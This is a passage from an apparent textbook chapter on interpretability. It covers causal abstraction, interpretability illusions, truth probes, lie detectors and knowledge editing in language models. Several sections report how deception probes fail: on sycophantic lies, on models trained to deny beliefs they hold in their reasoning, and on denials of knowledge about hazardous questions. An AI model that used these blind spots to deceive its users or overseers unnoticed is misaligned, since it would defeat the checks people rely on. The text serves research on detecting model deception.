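On the sentence about Mary and John, the activations are (−2.2, 0.4). The coordinates are therefore (−1, 2), and the network outputs "Mary". The source sentence is "When Alice and Bob met in the park, Alice gave a book to", with activations (−0.2, 1.4) and coordinates (1, 1), so the network outputs "Bob". Copying z₁ from the source into the target gives the coordinates (1, 2). We rotate these back into activations:

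h₁ = 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −1
h₂ = 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2

The network outputs the second name, "John", from (−1, 2). The algorithm also outputs "John" when given the names Mary and John and the pattern ABAB, so this interchange counts as a success. The network would not normally produce a sentence as strange as "John gave a drink to John".

Copying a single neuron would not have worked reliably. Copying only the second neuron gives activations of (−2.2, 1.4), z₁ is −0.2, and the answer is still "Mary". Copying only the first neuron gives "John" for this pair, but it fails for pairs in which z₂ is the same in both sentences.

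### Any network can match any algorithm

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires φ to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any invertible function. They prove that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts.
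- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs φ layer by layer. It first deals with the activations that a layer can have without an intervention in that layer. There are only countably many of these, and a single coordinate can take uncountably many values, so we can choose a φ for which each coordinate alone identifies the layer's complete activations. The coordinate assigned to the pattern encodes the pattern only because it encodes all the information in those activations.

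The proof then deals with the mixtures that interchanges create. After an interchange, one coordinate has the serial number of the sentence about Alice and Bob, and the rest have that of the sentence about Mary and John. This combination does not occur without an interchange, so we are still free to choose which activations φ⁻¹ returns for it. The two serial numbers determine the algorithm's answer, "John", so we let φ⁻¹ return activations from which the network outputs "John". There are uncountably many such activations and only countably many mixtures, so every mixture can have its own activations and φ remains invertible.

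The match in this construction comes entirely from the alignment map, which looks up the algorithm's answer and supplies activations that make the network give that answer, regardless of how the network normally computes its answers. The proof also uses activations that the layer never produces without an intervention there, so it would fail under a rule that patched activations must also occur on ordinary inputs.

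The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues tested this with invertible neural networks as alignment maps. Their first task was hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A small trained network answered correctly more than 99% of the time. One candidate algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. With nonlinear maps, its interchange accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. With rotations, it fell sharply in the third layer, which on its own might suggest that the two results are no longer there. Even on a network with random weights, the most complex map reached over 80%, where guessing would give about 50%.

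They then tested the ABAB–ABBA algorithm on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights. With a nonlinear map, interchange accuracy was 100% on randomly initialized models of every size. These models had not learned anything, so the alignment map must have been solving the task. They could also match the algorithm to the two smallest models, which never learned the task even with full training, though the match was worse after training than before.

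Training reduced how complex the map had to be. The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers was nearly perfect from the start, while maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on. Rotations came close to perfect only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. Finding a simple map that works is therefore better evidence than finding any map that works. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this favors linear representations, but say they cannot justify it formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself, so some of their accuracy may come from the rotation instead of the model.

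Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the nonlinear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only rotations, they may miss variables that the network stores nonlinearly. In the Othello network, for example, a rotation could not have isolated the color of a disc, because color was the product of two other quantities. But a match means nothing if researchers allow any transformation, and no principle determines which limit between these extremes to choose.

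### Explaining answers to new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and still defend causal abstraction. They compare the theorem to an argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under a loose definition of implementation, almost any physical object implements almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues reply that every match provides something real, a way to control the network in the algorithm's terms. They therefore accept that a network implements every algorithm it can be matched to, but they deny that every match explains the network's behavior, because a good explanation should also predict what the network does with new inputs.

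One example is a circuit for hierarchical equality with two intermediate units. The first unit computes *d₁*, which is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 otherwise. The second computes the final answer, *d₂*, directly from all four objects. No unit computes whether the second pair matches, but we can work it out from *d₁* and *d₂*, which are equal exactly when it does. This translation is invertible, so the algorithm that checks both pairs corresponds to the circuit. But to set the algorithm's first result to 0, we have to fix *d₁* and also replace the second unit's rule for computing *d₂*.

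The difference matters when the task changes. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by checking each pair and comparing the results, we would expect them to solve it with arrows too, as soon as they can tell up from down. We don't have that reason to expect the same of someone who works like the circuit, because they never judge the second pair by itself.

Sutter and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the indirect object task. Interchange accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data. The map had apparently learned something about particular names, not a general way to find the pattern. This supports the defence, since a requirement to generalize would have ruled out that match. But the defence is also narrower than the original hope for causal abstraction, because passing interchange tests is no longer enough to establish a match.

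Training found nearly perfect maps for indirect objects and for two of the three algorithms in the equality task. The third algorithm copies the first object and then computes the answer, and its accuracy stayed near 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this failure to the limited capacity of their maps. Geiger and colleagues also point out that the required maps are hard to find and that even invertible networks with many layers could not learn them, but this was true only of the third algorithm.

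### Several algorithms for one network

Restricting the map doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. According to Sutter and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match several parts of it.

The indirect object task has an obvious second algorithm, which finds the name of the giver and outputs the other name. It always agrees with the ABAB–ABBA algorithm on ordinary sentences. If the target is again "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the two algorithms predict these answers after an interchange:

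| Source sentence | If the pattern is copied | If the giver is copied |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John …, Mary gave | John | John |
| John and Mary …, Mary gave | Mary | John |
| John and Mary …, John gave | John | Mary |

An experiment that used only sources like the first one could not distinguish the algorithms. The other two sources can, because they change the order of the names. But a network could also find the giver in an early layer and use it to compute the pattern in a later one. Both algorithms would then pass, each in its own layer, and it would be a mistake to ask which one is correct.

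Changing the answer in one way does not rule out other mechanisms, as Joshi and colleagues cautioned about refusal. The claim that the model would have failed on a particular sentence without the copied coordinates is a stronger, counterfactual one, and requires further assumptions about what would have stayed the same. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that about half could be read as stronger than the method supported. They partly blame the field's unsettled vocabulary, in which "encodes" can mean anything from a correlation to a cause.

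Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions under which its evidence would single out one explanation. They want researchers to list these assumptions, test at least one, and say how the conclusions would change if it failed. One such assumption in distributed alignment search is the permitted form of φ, and Sutter and colleagues showed that the method's results depend heavily on it.

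The result of removing part of a network is hard to interpret when later layers compensate for the loss. McGrath and colleagues observed this compensation, known as self-repair. Suppose one part of a model adds 3 points to the lead of "Mary" over "John" and a backup adds 1, for a total lead of 4. If we remove the first part and the backup then adds 3 points, the lead falls only to 3. From that drop, we would infer that the removed part contributed 1 point, although it had supplied 3 of the 4.

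The model in this example can still find the answer without the removed part, so in one sense the part is unnecessary. But a description of how the model normally finds the answer would be wrong without it. An algorithm that describes only normal operation would also mispredict what happens when the part is removed, because it has no variable for the backup.

### Activations that the network never produces

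Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that an interchange can succeed for the wrong reason even when the map is linear. The intervention can change the answer through a "dormant" pathway that the network does not use on ordinary inputs.

Suppose one neuron is −1 on ABBA sentences and 1 on ABAB sentences, but no later layer uses it. A second neuron is 0 on every sentence, but if it were 1, later layers would switch to the other name. The network computes its normal answer from other neurons. Copying either neuron's value from an ABAB sentence into an ABBA sentence therefore does not change the answer.

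Now take the sum and the difference of the two neurons as new coordinates, which amounts to rotating by 45 degrees and rescaling. The target's activations are (−1, 0), so its sum and difference are both −1. The source's activations are (1, 0), so its sum is 1. If we copy only the sum, the target has a sum of 1 and a difference of −1. Converting back gives

h₁ = (1 − 1)/2 = 0
h₂ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1

The second neuron is now active, and the answer switches. The first neuron supplied the information about the pattern, the second changed the answer, and only the intervention connected them. But an experimenter who saw the switch would conclude that the sum represents the pattern and that the network uses it to choose the name. Distributed alignment search can easily find such a direction, because its training rewards only the right output.

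Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers explanations that researchers would want to keep. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to how the experiments were trained and evaluated. Makelov and colleagues do not reject such interventions, but ask for more evidence that researchers have found the right coordinates.

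In the two-neuron example, no sentence produces the activations (0, 1). The interchange computed by hand earlier avoids this problem if some ABAB sentence has the coordinates (1, 2), because the network would then produce (−1, 2) by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that interventions often create activations unlike the natural ones. For example, if the natural activations fill a disk of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disk. The same can happen with almost any other shape.

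They measured how far a model's activations departed from normal under three common methods, including a version of distributed alignment search. They also pointed out that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied some feature values by up to 15, which could take a model far from its normal activations.

Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, and "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway. In one of their examples, adding the average difference between two classes to an activation changes the network's decision as intended. In one of the two cases they calculate, the decision changes only because of a unit that is inactive on all natural inputs. A departure can also have no effect on the sentences tested but change the answer on others. Whether a departure does harm depends on what the researcher claims. If someone only wants to control the model, a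 hidden pathway may be good enough.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how often this happens when the hidden pathways are known. They planted such pathways in four language models with up to seven billion weights and ensured that the pathways stayed inactive on all the test sentences. One task was to choose the pronoun after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". When they ran distributed alignment search on the altered models, 81% to 100% of its successes on this task came mainly through the planted pathways, except when these were designed to keep every neuron within its natural range. On subject-verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but as high as 76% in the largest Qwen model.

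On the pronoun task, two common measures of how far patched activations are from natural ones did worse than chance at telling misleading interventions from genuine ones, since the misleading ones were often closer to natural activations. Liu and Chen got better results by rerunning the network with each later neuron held within its range on ordinary sentences with the same answer, and checking how much of the answer's lead disappeared. On the same task in GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers also reduced the share of successes that came through planted pathways from at least 98% to under 5%.

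The results for unaltered models are more reassuring. With standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes depended on neurons outside their natural range, and at most 0.3% did on indirect object sentences. But when Liu and Chen prevented the search from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal, about 30% of the Qwen model's remaining successes on subject–verb agreement depended on such neurons.

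This check caught between 80% and 94% of the planted cases in which neurons left their natural range, but at most 2.6% of those in which every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. The low figures therefore rule out the first kind of hidden pathway fairly well, but not the second. Self-repair can also distort the test, because later layers may compensate when the experimenter restricts earlier ones.

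### Matching tests on an anti-causal network

In the causal graph of the program that writes the sentences, an arrow runs from the pattern to the words. The network receives the words first and computes the pattern from them, much as the monitoring network computed rain from wet ground. If we test this graph unchanged, it fails with any alignment map, because changing later activations cannot change the words the network has already received.

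A fairer test turns the causal model into an algorithm that starts from the words. This "forward" algorithm writes the sentences that the program would produce with the patterns ABAB and ABBA, and records whether each one matches the actual words. It outputs the second name if only ABAB matches, and the first name otherwise. On ordinary sentences, it gives the same answers as the algorithm that reads the pattern directly.

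The two-neuron network from the hand calculation would fail this test if φ must be a rotation. The forward algorithm has two results that we can change separately, but the network has only one coordinate for the pattern. Suppose we assign z₁ to the ABAB result and copy its value from an ABAB sentence into the sentence about Mary and John. The algorithm now has a match for both patterns and outputs "Mary", but the network outputs "John". Assigning z₁ to the ABBA result causes the same disagreement, and mixing the coordinates doesn't remove it for all pairs.

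The test would correctly reject the forward algorithm, because this network does not generate sentences and compare them. But the network does have a world model. It represents who gave the drink to whom, and the interchange by hand showed that it uses this representation to choose the name. A researcher who expects a world model to run in causal order might miss this and report that the network has none. A low score can also mean that the network stores the variables in a form that rotations can't isolate. To show that the network has no world model, the researcher would need evidence that the representation is missing from the activations or has no effect on the answer.

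If φ can be arbitrarily nonlinear, researchers can make the opposite mistake. The theorem guarantees that any network that meets the five conditions can be matched perfectly to both the forward algorithm and the one that reads the pattern directly. A researcher who tried only one of them could report 100% accuracy and conclude that the network simulates how the sentences came about, or that it works backwards from the words, depending on which algorithm they tried.

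Comparing the two algorithms is informative only if both use the same restricted kind of map and the test includes interchanges for which they predict different answers. Running the same search on an untrained network would show how much the map can achieve on its own, and testing with new names would show whether it has memorized the old ones. The researcher would also have to check that the patched activations resemble those on real sentences, both neuron by neuron and in combination. Sutter and colleagues used untrained networks and new names, and Liu and Chen examined the activations, but neither group compared a forward algorithm with a backward one.

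## Reading a language model's beliefs with truth probes

A program chose the pattern behind each sentence about Mary and John, so researchers knew what a network should infer from the words. Ordinary text also has hidden causes, and some of them are facts. For example, Paris is in France, people learn this, and some of them write "Paris is in France". A language model receives only the sentences, so if it represents the fact, it has inferred a cause from its effects, which is anti-causal in the strict sense.

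Researchers try to read such facts from a model's activations, partly to detect when a model writes something that it represents as false. To do this, they train truth probes, which separate true sentences from false ones. But facts are not the only causes of what people write. Writers can be mistaken, lie or make up a story. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones could therefore be reading truth, what a typical writer would assert, or something that merely accompanies truth, such as a close association between the words:

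| Sentence | True? | Would a typical writer assert it? | Closely associated words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Australia. | no | no | no |
| Paris is not in Australia. | yes | yes | no |
| Paris is not in France. | no | no | yes |
| Bats are blind. | no | often | yes |

If the training sentences all resemble "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Australia", the probe could rely on truth, word association, or what people assert. Negated sentences can separate truth from word association, and common misconceptions can separate it from what people assert.

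### Training a truth probe

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) uses a typical procedure:

1. Collect sentences with known truth values, half of them true. One of the data sets has 1,594 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France."
2. Run each sentence through the model and record one layer's activations at the final period, where the model can have combined information from the whole sentence. For Llama-3.1-8B, this gives 4,096 numbers per sentence.
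3. Subtract the average activations of the training sentences.
4. Find a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for true sentences and low for false ones.
5. Test the probe on the 30% of sentences left out of training, and then on other kinds of sentence.

The weights define a "truth direction" in the space of possible activations. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) skips step 4 and finds a direction by subtracting the average activations of false sentences from those of true ones.

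A small example shows how either method can go wrong. Suppose a layer has two activations. One is 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones. The other is 2 if the city and country are closely associated and −2 if they are not. In sentences without "not", the averages are (1, 2) for true and (−1, −2) for false, so the difference is (2, 4). If we add negated sentences to the training data, the associations cancel out and the difference becomes (2, 0). The two probes give these scores:

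| Sentence | Activations | Trained without negations | Trained with negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Australia. | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Australia. | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France. | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The probe trained without negations is wrong about every negated sentence, although the layer represents truth perfectly.

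Real probes also fail in this way. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe that Poulis and colleagues trained on sentences about cities was nearly perfect on new city sentences from layer 4 onward. On negated sentences, its AUC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, so it almost always ranked false sentences above true ones. In the middle layers, it worked on both kinds. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes an earlier set of probes whose accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% on sentences with negations, even after some training on other negated sentences.

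*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that such failures depend more on the model than on the probe. Marks and Tegmark's results support this. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separated true from false "larger than" sentences was opposite to the one for "smaller than" sentences, but in LLaMA-2-70B the same direction worked for both. Larger models and later layers seem to represent truth more independently of the wording.

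### Searching for truth without labels

People have to label the training sentences, so an ordinary truth probe can learn their mistakes, and they can't label sentences whose truth they don't know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid labels with a method called contrast-consistent search. They gave the model each question twice, for example as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They removed the average difference between "Yes" and "No" texts, and then trained a probe to give each version a probability of being true. If these probabilities are p⁺ and p⁻, the probe's loss is

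(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1, and the second is small when at least one of them is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both probabilities are 0.5, the first term is 0 but the second is 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten data sets, Burns and colleagues' method answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, adjusted for a bias toward one option, were correct 67.2% of the time, and probes trained with labels were correct 83.7% of the time. Burns and colleagues also put questions with wrong answers before each new question. Most models were robust to this, but the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed above 82%. The probe seemed to find something closer to knowledge than the model's output.

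Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss cannot single out knowledge. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether they mention an animal, a probe has a loss of exactly zero if it gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the property is present and the reverse when it is absent. The proof does not show that training will find such a probe, so they tested whether it does, using movie reviews that the probe had to classify as positive or negative. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes perfectly separated the prompts by which word had been added.

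In a more realistic experiment, the prompt included a character's opinion of the review, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's tone. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the activations may only register whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt, rather than represent an opinion. This explanation doesn't work for another experiment, in which Alice gave no opinion on the text in question. The prompt said only that she dislikes capitalism and so always answers wrongly about companies. Almost half of the probes predicted her wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics, and these probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights.

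When a text is about a person called Alice, her opinion affects what comes next, so representing it helps a network predict the text. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people for the same reason. Each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, so adding more consistency requirements may not help a probe find the truth.

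### Truth, probability and control tasks

A truth probe could also be detecting how probable a text is. For the city sentences, the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a sentence correlates with its truth at 0.85. For the negated versions, the correlation is −0.63, because the model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country even after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to distinguish likely text from unlikely text. On some of the data sets where true sentences tend to be improbable, these probes did worse than chance at classifying sentences as true or false. Truth probes generalized much better, so they must be detecting more than probability.

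Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the model uses the truth direction. They asked it to label statements about Spanish words, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", as true or false, and added the truth direction to its activations on false statements. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model became as confident in false statements as in true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference between the average activations on true and false city sentences, including negated ones, scored 0.85. The weights of an ordinary probe scored only 0.33, although both methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well. But the difference between the average activations on likely and unlikely text scored 0.70, so changing the model's answer by adding a direction is weak evidence that the direction represents truth in particular. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that they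 can't distinguish truth from common belief using only uncontroversial statements.

Another possibility is that the probe has learned the task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a test for this. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains it with a probe for parts of speech, which could simply memorize that "walk" is a verb. In a control task, the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, relabels all the text accordingly, and trains the same kind of probe on the new labels. Only memorization can succeed at this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the usual measure:

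selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

To test a truth probe, we could give each city a random label, so that every sentence about Paris might count as "true" and every sentence about Rome as "false". If the probe reached 95% accuracy on the real labels and 60% on the random ones, its selectivity would be the difference, 35 percentage points. High selectivity would make memorization an unlikely explanation for the probe's accuracy, but the probe could still be detecting word associations instead of truth.

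A more specific control can test whether a probe relies on a particular feature that accompanies the one it is meant to detect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would help when copied into another run. Activations from earlier steps helped more often, so a probe could have scored well just by recognizing the step. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same step and trained control probes on them. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUC in one model and 0.26 in the other. For truth probes, we could shuffle the true and false labels among sentences with equally strong word associations.

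### Why predicting text can reward tracking truth

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that language models learn to represent truth because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. In 2,913 news articles, annotators marked 2.1% of events as definitely false, and two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak support for the proposal, because such labels normally mark events that the article itself presents as not having happened, rather than false statements by its writer.

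Their experiments with small transformers make the argument clearer. Each training sequence contained two facts, such as the capital of a country and the nationality of a politician. A hidden variable T determined whether both facts were correct or both were random. If a share ρ of the sequences is correct and there are many possible answers, a model that infers T from the first fact can reduce its loss on the second by

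−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

This is 0.69 nats if half the sequences are correct and 0.06 if 99% are. Even when 99% were correct, a one-layer transformer learned to linearly separate correct sequences from random ones. It memorized the facts within 1,000 training batches, but the separation appeared only after about 7,500.

T causes both facts in the sequence, so the transformer goes from effect to cause when it infers T from the first fact, and from cause to effect when it uses T to predict the second. But T describes how reliable the source is, not the state of the world. The transformer infers it by comparing the first fact with the answer it has memorized, which is the most frequent one in the training data, so a misconception that most writers repeated would count as true. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) makes the related proposal that models group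 similar writers into "personas" and use these to distinguish true statements from false ones.

Llama3-8B behaved as this account predicts. It assigned the correct answer a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after true ones. When Ravfogel and colleagues shifted its activations along the truth direction, this probability tended to rise again.

### Probes on new kinds of truth and new kinds of lies

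Recent studies have tested truth probes on data unlike their training data. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about lists of two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." The probe had an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five cities, whereas a probe trained on such lists reached 0.82. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes also transfer poorly between sets of ordinary questions, and that two probes transfer worse the less similar their directions are.

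*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, each probe had an AUC above 0.95 on its own kind of truth and also worked well on the other four. But on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise, the AUC was only about 0.55. A probe trained on all the data sets together did well on each of them. Poor transfer therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks a general truth direction. In the example with two activations, the model did represent truth, but the probe had to be trained on negated sentences to find it.

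Ying and colleagues also asked the model to "pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". A true statement violates the user's instruction here, so they counted it as a lie. On this test, the AUC should be near 0 for a probe that detects factual truth and near 1 for a probe that detects honesty toward the user. The AUC was again about 0.55, so the probes seem to detect neither property reliably in this setting.

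Detecting a lie also requires knowing what the model believes. A model trained to write that the sky is green is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found limited evidence of such beliefs in seven families of models that earlier studies had used to test lie detectors. They therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning reveals a belief that they deny in their answers. When the original models were prompted to lie, three detectors based on activations or output probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85, where guessing gives 0.5. On the trained liars, these medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. Another AI model that read the reasoning reached 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected models with revealing reasoning. They also corrected a calibration error in an earlier deception probe,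 which lowered its detection rate at 1% false alarms from at least 96% to 73.2%.

Some deception probes rely on features that merely accompany lying. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) notes that they often flag fiction and role-play. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) gives a more detailed example using Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models. In its hardest part, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer. The benchmark's standard probe had an AUC of 0.12 on Llama-3.3-70B, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUC of 0.916, because 125 of the 139 lies contain such a denial.

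To remove this clue, Al Zami and colleagues compared only replies that read "I do not know the answer." For Llama, this left 78 lies and 112 honest replies. Directions derived from honest and deceptive role-play then did no better than random ones. They also built a "knowledge direction" by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, each followed by the same denial. This direction separated lies from honest denials in two of the four models, and narrowly in a third. It works better here because a denial is a lie only if the model knows the answer. But on the benchmark as a whole, none of the detectors they tested caught half of the lies when allowed to flag 1% of honest answers.

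### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling a representation a belief. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: what researchers read from it is mostly correct on facts that the model should know.
- Coherence: the readings are logically consistent and don't depend on the wording.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works across different subjects.
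- Use: the model relies on it when producing its output.

Accuracy is not enough to show that a probe reads a model's beliefs, because on settled questions truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Coherence isn't enough either, as the experiments with Alice show. To test whether the model uses a representation, Herrmann and Levinstein suggest changing it. If we push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward "false", and the model then recommends using a newspaper to keep off the rain, the model was probably using that representation.

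The conditions can conflict. Ying and colleagues found that pushing activations along a direction specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, while pushing along a general truth direction made it do slightly worse. The general direction is more uniform, but the model seems to use it less.

None of the four conditions concerns causal order. A hypothetical model could store effects and derive their causes. For the Swiss city of Basel, it would store that prices are in francs and that international phone numbers begin with 41, and derive the country from those two facts. A probe for the country would be accurate. It would also be coherent if the model used the derived country to evaluate both "Basel is in Switzerland" and "Basel is not in Germany", and uniform if the model treated all cities this way.

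The model would pass only part of the test of use. If we overwrote "Switzerland" with "Germany" in its activations, it would name Germany as Basel's country. But it would still say that Basel uses francs, because it doesn't use the country to retrieve the currency. A model that stores the country and derives the currency from it would switch to euros. By Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions, the effect-storing model still has something like a belief about the country, but it doesn't use this belief to work out the country's effects.

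### Changing a fact and checking its consequences

Knowledge editing is a similar test, but the change is lasting. The experimenter changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer, for example that Basel is in Germany, and then checks other facts. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark for this test. A good edit of Basel's country should also change the answers to two-step questions, such as which currency people use there, and should still work when the question calls the city "Bâle". It should not change the answer to which river flows through the city. Well-known editing methods often failed to make such consistent changes. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), models did worst on the two-step questions, and in later tests performance declined as the number of steps increased. Researchers were still working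 on the problem in 2026, for example in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*.

*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) uses "ripple effect" in a second sense, to mean the side effects of an edit on a model's memory of other facts. Editing methods should eliminate these side effects. Both senses matter here because an edit can leave the currency unchanged and also damage the model's knowledge of the river.

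The place where a model retrieves a fact is not necessarily the best place to edit it. In causal tracing, researchers disrupt a model's activations for the subject of a sentence, then restore them in one place at a time to see where this brings back the right answer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared tracing results with the success of edits in different layers. The tracing results explained at most 3.2% of the variation in success beyond what the choice of layer already explained.

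If an edited model places Basel in Germany but still gives its currency as francs, it may store the currency separately, like the hypothetical model. Or the edit may only have made "Germany" more likely after "Basel is in", without changing the representation from which the model derives the currency. The edit may also take effect in a layer after the one that looks up the currency, or the model may be bad at two-step questions even without the edit. A model can also store a fact in only one direction, as with celebrities and their parents, so the edit may not affect a question about which cities are in Germany.

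Two further tests can narrow this down. We can tell the unedited model about an invented town in Germany and ask which currency people use there. If it answers "euros", it can derive a currency from a country. We can also write in the prompt that Basel has joined Germany and ask for Basel's currency. If the model answers "euros", it can work out the consequence of the change, and the failure after editing comes from the edit or from a stored answer that overrides the derived one. Neither test shows how the model normally finds Basel's currency.

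Editing an effect gives evidence about whether a model derives the cause from it. Basel could adopt the euro and remain in Switzerland, so changing its currency should not change its country. If the edited model placed Basel in Germany, this would suggest that the model derives a city's country from its currency. The evidence would be stronger if editing other cities' currencies also made the model place them in countries that use the new currency, because random damage from editing would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

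## Networks and agents trained with interventions

Checking whether an edited model still gives Basel's currency as francs tests how it handles a change in the world. Most of the networks described so far learned from processes that nobody disturbed, so their training did not require them to handle such changes. The strongest evidence that networks and agents can learn causal structure comes from those that learn from interventions or have to perform well after them.

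### Relearning after a change

Two factorizations of the same data can score equally well, but one may have less to relearn when conditions change. In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) proposed using this difference to find the causal direction. In their main experiment, a cause and its effect have ten possible values each. The table for the cause has 9 free entries, because the probabilities must add up to 1. The table for the effect has 9 free entries for each value of the cause, or 90 in total. If only the probabilities of the cause change, the causal model has to relearn 9 entries, while the reversed model has to relearn all 99.

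Bengio and colleagues trained both models on a lot of data, changed the probabilities of the cause, and continued training them on the new data. Across 10,000 runs, the causal model typically adapted faster. The gap was largest during the first 10 to 20 examples and then closed, because with enough new data both models fit equally well.

They then turned the speed of adaptation into a training signal. If *c* is the learner's confidence that A causes B, its loss is

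−ln(*c* × L(A→B) + (1 − *c*) × L(B→A))

where each L is the probability that one of the models gave to the new examples while adapting to them. Gradient descent raises *c* when the A→B model adapts better. The learner doesn't need to know what changed, but it needs many short episodes with different changes.

The causal model can lose its advantage when the intervention changes the effect instead of the cause. It may then have to relearn 90 entries, almost as many as the reversed model. Le Priol and Bengio (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, argue that adaptation speed depends mainly on how far a model's parameters have to move, and find cases in which the reversed model has the advantage.

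The weather stations provide an example. Suppose that someone installs heaters and coolers that make a random 35% of stations cold, regardless of altitude. The overall shares of cold and high stations stay the same, so each model has two entries to correct:

| Model | Entry | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | P(cold), if high | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Causal | P(cold), if low | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Reversed | P(high), if cold | 0.57 | 0.25 |
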